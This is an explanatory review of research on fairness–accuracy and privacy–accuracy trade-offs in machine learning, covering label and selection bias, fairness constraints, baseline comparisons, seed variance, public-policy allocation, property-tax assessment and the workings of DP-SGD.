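Data have label bias when they describe the right people but give some of them wrong labels, and selection bias when the people in them don't represent the population. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2023) illustrates label bias with a US health-care algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. Less money had been spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score. The paper's example of selection bias is the Dutch tax administration's model for detecting benefit fraud, which relied heavily on tips from the public. If people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch citizens for the same offence, the data contained too many fraudulent foreigners and too few fraudulent citizens.

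In Favier and colleagues' model, label bias flips a person's label with a probability that depends only on their true label and group. The people and their features stay the same, so a classifier has the same approval rates on the biased data as on the fair data. Selection bias instead removes people from the data, with a probability that depends on their label and group. This changes the mix of people and therefore the approval rates.

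Suppose the 10 qualified people in group B are missing from the employer's data instead of mislabelled. The correct classifier now approves 25 of 50 people in group A and 15 of 40 in group B, so it appears to have a 12.5-point gap in approval rates. A developer could close the gap by approving five more people in group B, but all five would be unqualified. In the full population, this policy approves 60% of group B and 50% of group A, and accuracy falls from 100% to 95%. Favier and colleagues prove that if selection bias harms one group and not the other, the model that is fair in the full population will show a gap on the sample, unless the features reveal nothing about the label within the affected group.

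The two biases therefore need different remedies. If the groups truly have equal rates of positive labels, requiring demographic parity moves a classifier in the right direction under label bias but too far under selection bias. Reweighing suits selection bias better. It weights each combination of group and label so that group and label become statistically independent. In the example, each remaining qualified person in group B counts as about 1.19 people and each unqualified one as 0.89.

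Reweighing can't help with people whose outcomes nobody observes. A university, for example, sees grades only for the students it admitted. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier approach that gives every applicant some chance of admission and divides each observed loss by that chance, so that unlikely admissions count for more. That approach handles bias in the grades separately, with a fairness constraint. Rateike and colleagues add the features of rejected applicants to the training data, because learning from admitted students alone gave unstable decisions.

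### When a fairness constraint recovers the right classifier

A constraint normally lowers accuracy on the data used for training, but it can raise accuracy on the true distribution if the training data are biased. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove this for equal opportunity in *Recovering from Biased Data*. Suppose the best possible classifier would accept 90 people in group B, of whom 60 have positive labels and 30 have negative labels. If two thirds of the positive cases are missing from the training data, 20 positives and 30 negatives remain. A learner that only minimises error on those data will reject all 90 people.

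Equal opportunity prevents this mistake. A learner that rejects every positive case in group B must also reject every positive case in group A, which adds many errors if group A is large. The best classifier still satisfies the constraint on the biased data, because removing or mislabelling positive cases at random doesn't change the share of those remaining that it accepts. Under the conditions of the proof, the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data is therefore also the most accurate on the true data.

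Those conditions are demanding. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal rates of positive labels in the two groups, and best classifiers that err equally often in both, with errors spread evenly. It also requires that the labels not be too noisy and that group A be large enough. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) rederives the result from group-specific thresholds, but for the same stylised distribution.

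Demographic parity and equalized odds recover the best classifier under narrower conditions than equal opportunity does, and the employer example shows why. The correct classifier satisfied equal opportunity in both cases, but it appeared to violate equalized odds when the 10 people were mislabelled and demographic parity when they were missing. A developer who enforced the violated metric on the biased data would have ruled out the correct classifier.

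### Experiments with injected bias

Researchers rarely have the true labels, so in many experiments they start with data they treat as fair and add bias to it. The best-known example is *Unlocking Fairness*, in which Wick, Panda and Tristan used synthetic data and the COMPAS records on reoffending. They treated the recorded reoffending as the truth and biased a copy of the labels. They also drew a subsample of COMPAS in which both groups reoffended at the same rate. They measured fairness as the ratio of the two groups' rates of positive predictions and averaged each result over ten datasets or random splits.

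Wick and colleagues used the equalised COMPAS data to train classifiers that differed only in how much weight they gave to fairness. The fairer classifiers scored lower on the biased labels and higher on the original ones. The more label bias the researchers added, the more fairness methods outperformed ordinary training on the original labels.

The result changed when they kept the original difference in reoffending rates. Enforcing fairness then lowered accuracy even on the labels they treated as true, until the injected bias became large enough to outweigh the difference between the groups. Correct labels therefore remove the conflict between accuracy and demographic parity only if the groups' true rates are equal or nearly equal.

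A further test held label bias at 20% and added selection bias to the training data. Reweighing and a fairness penalty computed on the training data overcorrected and became unfair to the other group, and their accuracy fell on both sets of labels. A third method computed its penalty on unlabelled people from the undistorted population, and its fairness ratio stayed close to 1. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) called the assumption that the unlabelled data are fair a critical limitation and criticised the lack of real datasets. The meta-reviewer recommended accepting the paper for its ideas, despite its weak experiments.

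Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, ran a broader version of this test on education data. They used records of 649 students in a Portuguese course and about 7,000 students in each of two Open University courses, where men and women passed at similar rates. They injected label bias by subtracting a penalty from one group's scores before applying the pass mark. They also created three kinds of selection bias: random selection removed members of the disadvantaged group at random, self-selection removed mostly its low-scoring members, and malicious selection removed its successful members along with unsuccessful members of the other group. They then compared eight fairness methods at increasing levels of bias, leaving out random selection because it had a negligible effect on the models.

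On the Open University science course, the two methods that performed best on the fair labels looked poor on the biased ones. Three others looked good on the biased labels but lost a great deal of accuracy on the fair ones. Which methods worked depended on the type of bias:

| Method | Under label bias | Under selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing the training data | Mostly helped, but less than some others | Worked very well |
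| Relabelling borderline training cases to reach demographic parity | Mostly helped | Added unfairness |
| Changing uncertain predictions to reach demographic parity | Best at moderate and high bias | Added unfairness |
| Removing the group from the features | Helped unless most people's labels were biased | Worked very well |

Both relabelling methods can only make labels more favourable for the disadvantaged group and less favourable for the other group. Under self-selection, the disadvantaged people who remain in the data are unusually successful, so a model trained on that data already favours their group, and relabelling makes it favour them more. Removing group membership from the features worked partly because passing was almost unrelated to sex in the original data. It would work less well if other features revealed the group.

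Selection bias often distorted the test more than the model. With enough data and informative features, models learned nearly the same rule from a skewed sample as from an unskewed one, but the same skew in the test data made their fair predictions look unfair. The evidence for reweighing is mixed. In Favier and colleagues' own synthetic experiments on selection bias, it performed worse than theory predicted. They suspected that random forests, which combine many decision trees, respond weakly to weights, but Legast and colleagues also used random forests when they got good results with reweighing.

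### Real data with two sets of labels

Bias that experimenters inject into labels follows whatever rule they chose. *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* argues that such simulated labels are unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions, and presents a dataset with both biased and fairer labels for real students. The biased labels are people's predictions of how the students would do at school, and the fairer labels are the students' actual results. Lenders and Calders (2022) report in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* that the people making the predictions were biased against men.

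Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, compared fairness methods on a version with 856 students and 20 features. They trained every model on the human predictions, varied the strength of each fairness method, and averaged the results over five random splits. When they also tested on the human predictions, fairer models were less accurate. When they tested on actual results, fairer models were more accurate. Methods with the better trade-off on the human predictions did worse on the actual results, so a developer who chose a method by the usual test, on human predictions, would have tended to pick a worse one.

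This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the bias came from real people. But it comes from one small dataset, and Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that the actual results probably contain some bias too. The Portuguese data used by Legast and colleagues come from the same original collection, so the two studies are not fully independent. Predicting grades is also an unusually favourable case because every student eventually receives one, whereas a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

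### Choosing the ideal data

Some researchers claim more generally that the trade-off disappears if accuracy is measured against ideal data. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020) base a proof of this kind on mismatched hypothesis testing, where someone must tell two ideal distributions apart but sees only distorted versions of them. Here the two distributions are the features of qualified and unqualified people. Dutta and colleagues assume that the labels are correct but the features are distorted, with more noise for the disadvantaged group.

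They measure how well the features separate the two kinds of people with Chernoff information,

C(P₀, P₁) = −min log Σₓ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u,

where P₀ and P₁ are the feature distributions of unqualified and qualified people, and the minimum is over u between 0 and 1. A higher value means that the best classifier makes fewer errors. If the value differs between groups, equalising their false negative rates worsens this measure of accuracy for at least one group.

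Suppose half of each group is qualified, and test scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Qualified people average 4 in both groups. Unqualified people average 0 in group A and 1 in group B, so the Chernoff information is 2 for group A and 1.125 for group B. The most accurate pass mark for group A is 2, and 2.3% of its qualified members fall below it. The most accurate pass mark for group B is 2.5, and 6.7% of its qualified members fall below it. Equal opportunity requires lowering group B's pass mark to 2. Now suppose that, in the ideal data, unqualified people in group B also average 0.

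| Pass mark for group B | Qualified people rejected | Error on the given data | Error on the ideal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 9.1% | 2.3% |

The lower pass mark is fair in both columns, but it raises group B's error on the given data and lowers it on the ideal data. Dutta and colleagues prove that for any fair classifier with less than the best possible accuracy on the given data, there are ideal distributions on which it is both fair and as accurate as possible.

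The proof shows that such distributions exist, but not that they describe real people. The ideal data in the example are based only on an assumption that unqualified members of group B should have scored a point lower. If that assumption is wrong, the lower pass mark does admit more unqualified people. Dutta and colleagues also derive a condition under which collecting more features improves the separation between qualified and unqualified people. That remedy is easier to test because it improves accuracy on real cases.

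Another approach builds the ideal data from a causal model. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, propose a "fictitious, normatively desired" world in which protected attributes such as race have no causal effects. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, tested two methods that approximate this world. One replaces a disadvantaged person's debt, for example, with that of someone at the same rank in the other group. In 25 simulations with a known ideal world, stronger fairness constraints lowered performance on the original data but raised it on the ideal data and on both approximations.

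They then applied the methods to 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, where lenders had approved 67.9% of white and 48.6% of black applicants. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random approved applicant above a random rejected one.

| Data used for training and testing | Demographic parity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.1 points | 0.716 |
| First method (fairadapt) | 1.1 points | 0.712 |
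| Second method (warping) | 0.6 points | 0.713 |

On the transformed data, the gaps in false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive parity were also at most 2.5 points. These small gaps are consistent with Chouldechova's identity, because the methods are designed to equalize the groups' rates of positive outcomes.

The mortgage result is much weaker evidence than the simulations. Leininger and colleagues transformed both the training and test data, including the outcomes, so the AUC of 0.713 measures how well the model predicts adjusted approvals and can't show how many real borrowers would repay. Even the original labels record lenders' decisions, so accuracy on them measures agreement with past lenders. The method also depends on a causal diagram that the researchers assumed, and nobody can check the result against the true ideal world.

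The choice of ideal world is partly moral. Suppose past discrimination left one group with less wealth, which makes repayment harder. The difference in repayment is then real, and a lender that ignores it will have more defaults. One can still argue that applicants shouldn't bear the consequences of that discrimination, but better labels wouldn't settle who should bear the loss. Leininger and colleagues justify equal rates by presuming that the differences come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. One version of Bothmann and colleagues' framework keeps some causal effects if people judge them acceptable, so two analysts can build different ideal data from the same records.

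Data can sometimes rule out an assumption about bias, but they rarely identify the right correction. Favier and colleagues give an invented dataset in which 71% of men and 27% of women have positive labels. They show that label bias could not have produced this dataset if the true rates were equal for both sexes, but could have if men and women with the same degree were equally likely to deserve a positive label. In a second dataset, with positive-label rates of 56% and 44%, the true rates could be equal, but the shared rate could be anything from one third to two thirds.

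Narrowing that range requires evidence from outside the dataset. In hiring, one source is audit studies, in which researchers send employers applications that differ only in signals of race or sex. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues use such studies to test fairness methods, because the matched applications let them check, without relying on past hiring decisions, how a classifier treats equally qualified candidates.

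## Weak baselines, noise and systems that can improve on both counts

Even with correct labels, a study can report a trade-off that better work would remove. It may compare a new fairness method with a poor version of an old one, or train each model only once, so that chance differences look like an effect. And if the system in use is badly built, a better design may improve both its accuracy and its fairness, even if the best possible system would have to trade one for the other.

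### Comparing fairness methods on equal terms

The group thresholds described earlier are a form of postprocessing, because they adjust the decisions of a finished model. Preprocessing changes the training data, and inprocessing changes the training process. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed postprocessing for equalized odds in 2016, and hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, checked such claims by training 11,000 models.

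They found two common errors in earlier comparisons. The first is comparing methods that enforce fairness to different degrees. Preprocessing and inprocessing usually leave a small gap in error rates between groups, while researchers usually use postprocessing to remove the gap entirely, partly because popular software had no efficient way to remove only part of it. Accuracy tends to fall fastest near exact equality, so postprocessing looks worse even if it would do just as well with the same gap. The second error is comparing methods that use different base models. If a new method starts from gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and postprocessing starts from logistic regression, the new method may win only because its base model predicts better.

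Cruz and Hardt correct both errors with a step called unprocessing. They take a model trained to be fair and, ignoring fairness, choose the thresholds for each group that make it as accurate as possible. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are. They can then postprocess any model's scores to reach any chosen gap between groups. In the following invented example, A is an ordinary model, B was trained to be fair, and the gap is the larger of two differences between groups, in false positive rate and in true positive rate.

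| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A, as trained | 83% | 30 points |
| A, postprocessed to exact equality | 78% | 0 points |
| B, as trained | 80% | 5 points |
| B, unprocessed | 81% | 28 points |
| A, postprocessed to B's gap | 81.5% | 5 points |

A study that reported only the first three rows would show B as two points more accurate than postprocessing, but with a small gap. However, B's scores are worse than A's, since B reaches only 81% accuracy without a fairness requirement. At the same 5-point gap, A is 1.5 points more accurate than B.

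Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from US census surveys, such as income, employment and health insurance, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, and one task from a much smaller survey of medical care. This gave 11 scenarios: the census tasks with four racial groups, the same tasks with two, and the medical task. They compared four ordinary learning algorithms and 16 combinations of these with five fairness methods, and trained 50 versions of each with randomly chosen settings, for a total of 1,000 models per scenario. In each scenario they unprocessed all the models, picked the most accurate one on validation data, and postprocessed its scores to a series of gaps one percentage point apart. They measured the results on separate test data.

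In every scenario, the curve from that single model matched or beat all 1,000 models, within 95% confidence intervals. The preprocessing methods did worst and lost a lot of accuracy. The best inprocessing methods came closer, but one of them took about ten times as long to train as gradient boosting alone, while finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds.

In three of the five census tasks with four groups, however, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that these methods may benefit from the extra computation they use. A developer who wants the most accurate scores should therefore consider such models too, and decide afterwards how fair the final classifier should be.

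Theory had predicted much of this. Hardt, Price and Srebro proved that if a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, postprocessing them produces a classifier close to the best possible under equalized odds. Woodworth and colleagues later constructed cases where postprocessing falls short, but Cruz and Hardt found no such cases in their data.

These results shrink the optimisation gap but do not remove the frontier. Unprocessed thresholds are the most accurate for a given set of scores, so fairer thresholds can at best match their accuracy. In the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 points between racial groups. Exact equality requires a pair of false positive and true positive rates that every group can reach, so groups whose outcomes are easier to predict may get worse decisions than the model could give them. The classifier may have to decide some of their cases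 at random. In one example, allowing a gap of 5 points made this unnecessary.

The choice of groups also affects how much conflict can be measured. When Cruz and Hardt kept only the two largest racial groups, the gap in the income task fell from 38 to 16 points. In two other tasks, it was under one point before anyone applied a fairness method, which left little room for a trade-off in a two-group study of those tasks.

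### Where postprocessing may fail or be illegal

All this evidence comes from tabular data, on which gradient boosting probably gets close to the true probabilities. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they covered only equalized odds, although theory also favours group thresholds for demographic parity and equal opportunity. The medical survey had only 49,075 records, and its confidence intervals were wide enough to hide a modest advantage for another method.

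A greater obstacle is that postprocessing needs to know each person's group when it makes a decision. US law distinguishes disparate impact, where a policy harms one protected group more than another, from disparate treatment, which *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes as intentionally offering different services because of group membership. Setting a separate threshold for each race may count as disparate treatment even if the purpose is to reduce disparate impact. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* notes that a government body making race-conscious decisions needs strong evidence that a disparity exists, that the body itself caused it, and that the correction is necessary.

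Some methods avoid using group labels at decision time. *CAFP* (2026), for example, averages a model's outputs over two queries per case. But these methods can't recover the accuracy that group labels would have allowed. In the earlier lending example, parity lowered accuracy seven times as much when the lender couldn't use group membership. We therefore can't infer much from Cruz and Hardt's results about how small the loss would be where the law forbids separate thresholds for each group.

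### Differences between training runs

Training the same kind of model twice can give different results, because the training sample and the order of the examples are partly matters of chance. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* measures the effect on individual people. It defines self-consistency as the probability that two models from the same training process, fitted to different samples, make the same decision about a person. If B₀ of B models reject someone and B₁ approve them, the estimate is

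SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

With 101 models, self-consistency is 1 if they all agree about a person, 0.76 if they split 87 to 14, and about 0.5 if they split 51 to 50. In the last case, the person's outcome depends almost entirely on which model the developer happened to train.

The researchers trained 101 random forests on resampled versions of the COMPAS data. About half of the defendants in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5. Individual models had very different error rates for the two racial groups, but these differences largely cancelled out across the models. A researcher who trained only a few models could find a large gap by chance, apply a fairness method, retrain, and credit the method with shrinking a gap that would have shrunk anyway.

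The researchers also combined the 101 models into an ensemble that makes no decision about a person whose self-consistency is below 0.75. Nearly all the benchmarks they tested came out close to fair on error rates without any fairness method. But the ensemble itself did not always narrow the gap:

| Data and measure | Average of single models | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Adult census data, false negative rates of men and women | 6.3 points | 4.1 points |
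| New York mortgages, false negative rates by ethnicity | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |
| COMPAS, false positive rates by race | 2.1 points | 3.0 points |

The average gap in the last two rows was small from the start, which suggests that larger gaps reported for single models may be partly due to chance. A clear difference remained in only two cases, one of which was the Adult data.

The ensemble's gains in accuracy should also be interpreted with caution, because it makes no prediction for some people. On the Adult data, single random forests misclassified 17% of people, while the ensemble misclassified only 8% of those it decided on. Predictions for the rest would have been wrong close to 40% of the time. On COMPAS, an ensemble of random forests would make no prediction for almost half of the defendants, and a judge would still have to decide their cases. Chance can't explain every measured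 gap either. Cruz and Hardt's 38-point gap came from a task with 1.6 million records, far too many for sampling error to produce a gap that large.

Confidence intervals don't necessarily protect against this mistake, because they usually reflect only the uncertainty from which cases are in the test set. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, separated this uncertainty from the variation between training runs in a speech-recognition model. They adapted the model to 460 hours of recordings six times, each with a different seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. Among Black speakers, for whom the model worked worst, the share of words it got wrong varied by 4.68 percentage points between seeds, but the 95% interval from a single run was only 1.76 points wide.

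Ginjala and colleagues also changed how strongly the model compressed audio, which could plausibly affect fairness. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in their main measure of the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. For gender and age, compression accounted for more of the variation than the seed did. Ordinary validation would not have revealed the seed's effect on these gaps, because the error rate on recordings similar to the training data varied by only 0.04 points between seeds. Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the effect but did not remove it. They also cite an earlier study of toxic-text classifiers in which changing only the seed moved a model from the best to the worst position on a trade-off between fairness and performance.

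Chance can even produce a whole trade-off curve. Suppose someone trains the same model five times and gets these invented results:

| Run | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 6 points |
| 2 | 85.0% | 7 points |
| 3 | 84.9% | 3 points |
| 4 | 84.8% | 5 points |
| 5 | 84.7% | 2 points |

Run 1 beats run 2 on both fairness and accuracy, and run 3 likewise beats run 4. Researchers normally discard the beaten models when drawing a Pareto frontier, which leaves runs 1, 3 and 5. Among these, each fairer model is less accurate. This pattern is guaranteed, because any model that was both less fair and less accurate than another has been removed. The slope is therefore evidence of a conflict only if it reappears when the researcher retrains the models or tests them on new data.

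Measured fairness can change even when the model stays the same. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used a 24-billion-parameter language model to classify people's employment status. They compared standard arithmetic with a faster configuration that uses less precise numbers. The faster version classified 54% of people as employed instead of 45%, and the gap between the sexes fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, below the audit's limit of 5. When Zhang and Chu made both versions classify the same number of people as employed, the faster version also failed the audit. At the original thresholds, whenever the verdict changed between configurations, the gap was close enough to the limit for sampling error to explain the result.

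### Choosing people for limited places

Public agencies often have to choose a fixed number of people to help. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four such problems. Three came from projects with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from a crowdfunding site for schools.

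| Task | What the model predicted | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Serious safety violations | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for students in El Salvador | Dropping out of school | Students over the usual age for their grade and others |
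| Help for classroom fundraising | Failure to reach the funding goal | Schools with more and less poverty |

The number of places, k, was fixed in advance at 500 people in the mental health project, 10,000 students in El Salvador and 1,000 classroom projects. Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy as precision in the top k, the share of those selected who had the predicted outcome. They measured fairness by comparing recall, the share of people with the outcome whom the programme selected, between groups. Equal recall is the criterion known as equal opportunity.

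To equalise recall, they ranked people by risk within each group and calculated what share of the group's true cases the programme would reach at each point in the ranking. They then filled the k places so that this share was the same for every group. They used past data to work out how many places each group should get, then applied those numbers to a later set of people, as an agency would have to do.

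Before the adjustment, recall was 50% higher for white people than for others in the mental health project, and the disparity reached 250% in El Salvador. Afterwards, recall was much more equal. In an initial test on the mental health data, the adjustment lowered precision by an average of 0.06 percentage points across all the models, which is less than one person in 500. In the main comparison, precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four tasks. None of the changes was statistically significant, but some tasks had few time periods to compare, so this is weaker evidence than the small size of the changes.

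An invented example shows how the loss can be so small. A programme has 100 places and gives 70 to group 1 and 30 to group 2. Of those selected, 42 people in group 1 and 18 in group 2 need help, so precision is 60%. Group 1 contains 100 people in need and group 2 contains 60, so recall is 42% for group 1 and 30% for group 2. Now the programme moves ten places from group 1 to group 2. The ten people who lose their places each have a 48% chance of needing help, and the ten who gain them each have a 46% chance. Recall becomes 37.2% for group 1 and 37.7% for group 2, while precision falls only to 59.8%.

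If the ten new people had only a 20% chance of needing help, precision would fall by 2.8 points and recall in group 2 would still be only 33%. This could happen if the data were much worse at predicting need in group 2. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses in such cases. They also suspect that a programme with more places would lose more, because it would reach people with lower scores, among whom true cases are rarer. But when they varied the number of places in the mental health project, precision stayed essentially the same with and without the adjustment.

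More complicated methods did not help. Choosing the best model separately for each group gave no clear gain and worked worse for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the mental health data. The researchers suspect that, with so few cases, the method picked models that had looked good by chance. The method became competitive once they resampled the data so that Hispanic people made up more than 20%.

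"You actually can get both," Ghani said of fairness and accuracy in the university announcement *Machine Learning Can Be Fair and Accurate* (Aupperlee, 2021). The evidence supports that in practice for these four programmes. But the method again uses group membership, and the result depends on having people with similar chances of needing help on both sides of the cutoff.

### Property tax assessments

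In property taxation, fairness as usually defined is much easier to reconcile with accuracy. US counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated market value. If a county overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones, owners of cheap homes pay a larger share of their home's actual value in tax, which makes the tax regressive. An assessment that matched every sale price would be perfectly accurate and, by this definition, perfectly fair.

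*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, published in May 2026, uses 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 counties. Assessments in almost all the counties were regressive on one standard measure, and less accurate assessments tended to be less fair. To see what happens when a model improves, the researchers trained two simple statistical models for each of 2,059 counties. One used three features of each home, such as its size and age, and the other used up to 12 more. In 908 counties, accuracy and fairness both changed by a statistically significant amount, and in 907 of these both improved.

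That is the basis for the finding that the gains coincide more than 99% of the time. It leaves out the 1,151 counties where at least one of the changes was too small to detect. The researchers acknowledge that the three-feature models were also a weak baseline, so they ran a second test that added neighbourhood census data, such as income and education but not race, to the counties' actual assessments. Among 1,619 counties without legal caps on assessment increases, 238 had significant changes in both measures. The two measures both improved in 229 of those counties and conflicted in nine.

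The researchers also derived a formula for when accuracy and fairness diverge. Let β be the slope of a line that relates the logarithm of a home's assessment ratio (its assessed value divided by its sale price) to the logarithm of its sale price. A slope of zero means a proportional tax, and a negative slope means a regressive one. If models A and B have the same average prediction, then

β_B − β_A = [(Var_B − Var_A) + (MSE_A − MSE_B)] / (2σ²),

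where Var is the variance of a model's predictions, MSE is its mean squared error, and σ² is the variance of sale prices, all on the logarithmic scale. A more accurate model is therefore less fair when the variance of its predictions falls by more than its squared error does. In this invented example, σ² is 1:

| Model | Squared error | Variance of predictions | β | Fall in assessment ratio when price doubles |
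|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 | 0.69 | −0.3 | 19% |
| B | 0.18 | 0.38 | −0.4 | 24% |
| C | 0.14 | 0.74 | −0.2 | 13% |

Model B makes smaller random errors than model A but pulls its estimates towards the average home price, so it is more accurate but also more regressive. Model C can tell cheap homes from expensive ones better than A can, so it is both more accurate and less regressive than A.

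The same algebra suggests why conflicts were so rare. If a model predicts the true average log price of homes with the same recorded features, β equals −MSE/σ². Fairness and accuracy are then the same quantity on different scales, so any feature that improves one must improve the other. Real models only approximate this, and the main results used other measures (average percentage error, and a ratio that compares how cheap and expensive homes are assessed). Still, the near-perfect agreement is probably due largely to the close tie between this definition of fairness and accuracy.

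Appeals can make property tax assessments more accurate on average but less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Suppose a county assesses a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $550,000, and only the second owner appeals and wins a reduction to $500,000. The average error falls from 15% to 10%, but the cheaper home's effective tax rate goes from 9% higher than the other home's to 20% higher.

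Many counties had a lot of room to improve. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used statistical valuation models, and the most common reason for not using them was a belief that current methods worked at least as well. The researchers warn that the results may not apply to offices already near the frontier. Sale prices are also an imperfect standard, since discrimination can lower what buyers pay for homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods.

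### Testing whether a system can improve

These studies show that making an existing system fairer doesn't have to make it less accurate, but they don't refute the theorems about the best possible systems. A county can add features to its system and improve both fairness and accuracy until it reaches the limit of what any system can achieve, where the two may or may not still conflict.

Whether a system can improve matters legally because, in many settings, US law allows a policy with a disparate impact if it serves a legitimate need and no less discriminatory alternative would serve that need as well. Auerbach and colleagues designed a statistical test for such an alternative. An analyst uses half of the data to train a candidate algorithm and the other half to check whether the candidate is fairer than the current system and more accurate for both groups. Because a lucky split could produce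 a false success, the analyst repeats this with several random splits and takes the median p-value. The analyst can conclude at the 5% level that the system can improve only if the median is below 2.5%.

Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to one hospital's use of the cost-based health-care algorithm described earlier. The data covered 48,784 patients, and the hospital enrolled the 3% with the highest risk scores in an intensive care-management programme. They counted an algorithm as more accurate if the patients it selected had more chronic illnesses the following year, and as fairer if that number differed less between black and white patients. Their candidate algorithms predicted illness instead of cost and, like the hospital's algorithm, did not use race.

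The candidates were more accurate for both groups and also fairer, with a median p-value of 0.0001 over seven splits. The hospital therefore could not have defended the disparity as necessary for accuracy in this sense. Fairness could be greatly improved without any loss of accuracy, but the researchers could not establish that large gains in accuracy were possible without a loss of fairness.

The test is less informative when it finds no improvement. The analyst may have searched too narrowly or had too little data, so a failed search doesn't show that a system has reached the frontier.

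## Privacy and accuracy: the cost of clipping and noise

Differentially private training limits how much a model can learn from any one person, so it can lower accuracy even when every label is correct. Some of that loss follows from the privacy guarantee itself. But researchers have greatly reduced the loss since 2016 without weakening the guarantee, so much of the loss early studies measured came from the training method.

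### How DP-SGD works

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, which indicates how to change each of the network's parameters to reduce its error on them. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave DP-SGD its standard form, in which a step has five parts:

1. Sample a batch. Each of the N training examples enters it with probability q = B/N, so the batch contains B examples on average.
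2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by dividing it by max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
4. Sum the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by B.
5. Move the parameters against this noisy average, and add the privacy spent to a running total.

Adding or removing one example changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most C, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size.

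Clipping can distort the direction of learning. Suppose a model has one parameter and a batch contains two examples with gradients of 5 and −1, which average 2. Clipping at C = 1 changes the gradients to 1 and −1, so their average is zero and the model learns nothing from the batch. A larger C would preserve more of the difference but add more noise, because the noise is proportional to C. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

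The damage from noise depends on the batch size and the number of parameters. With C = 1 and σ = 1, the noise in each coordinate after averaging is about 0.0039 for a batch of 256 and about 0.00006 for a batch of 16,384. Every parameter receives its own noise, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. In a network with a million parameters, that length is about 3.9 at batch size 256 and 0.06 at batch size 16,384, while the average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than 1. Cattan, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning with Differential Privacy Necessitates an Additional Hyperparameter Search*, give the growth of noise with network size as a likely reason why enlarging a network can make private training worse when it would improve ordinary training.

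### Batch size and the privacy budget

Larger batches also spend more privacy, because each person's data enters more of them. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, a given person appears in about 0.5% of batches of 256 but in 33% of batches of 16,384. Abadi and colleagues proved that, over a range of settings, a training run of T steps is private if

σ ≥ c · q√(T log(1/δ)) / ε,

where c is a constant. At a fixed σ, doubling the batch size therefore doubles ε over the same number of steps. To keep ε unchanged, the developer would have to train for a quarter as many steps.

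Dividing σC by B gives the noise that remains after averaging. Since q = B/N, the batch size cancels:

noise per coordinate = c · C√(T log(1/δ)) / (Nε).

Within the theorem's range, a larger batch doesn't reduce the noise at a given ε, but doubling the number of people in the data halves it. Large batches help in practice because small ones fall outside that range, so a developer can enlarge them without raising σ in proportion. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, note that the benefit fades beyond a batch size roughly proportional to N√(ε/T).

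The measured trade-off also depends on how privacy loss is calculated. For 10,000 steps with q = 1% and σ = 4, the best general theorem available before 2016 gave ε = 9.34. Abadi and colleagues developed a method that tracks the privacy loss of Gaussian noise more precisely, and it gave ε = 1.26 for the same run. The model and its accuracy were the same in both calculations, so part of the earlier trade-off was an artifact of a loose bound on privacy loss.

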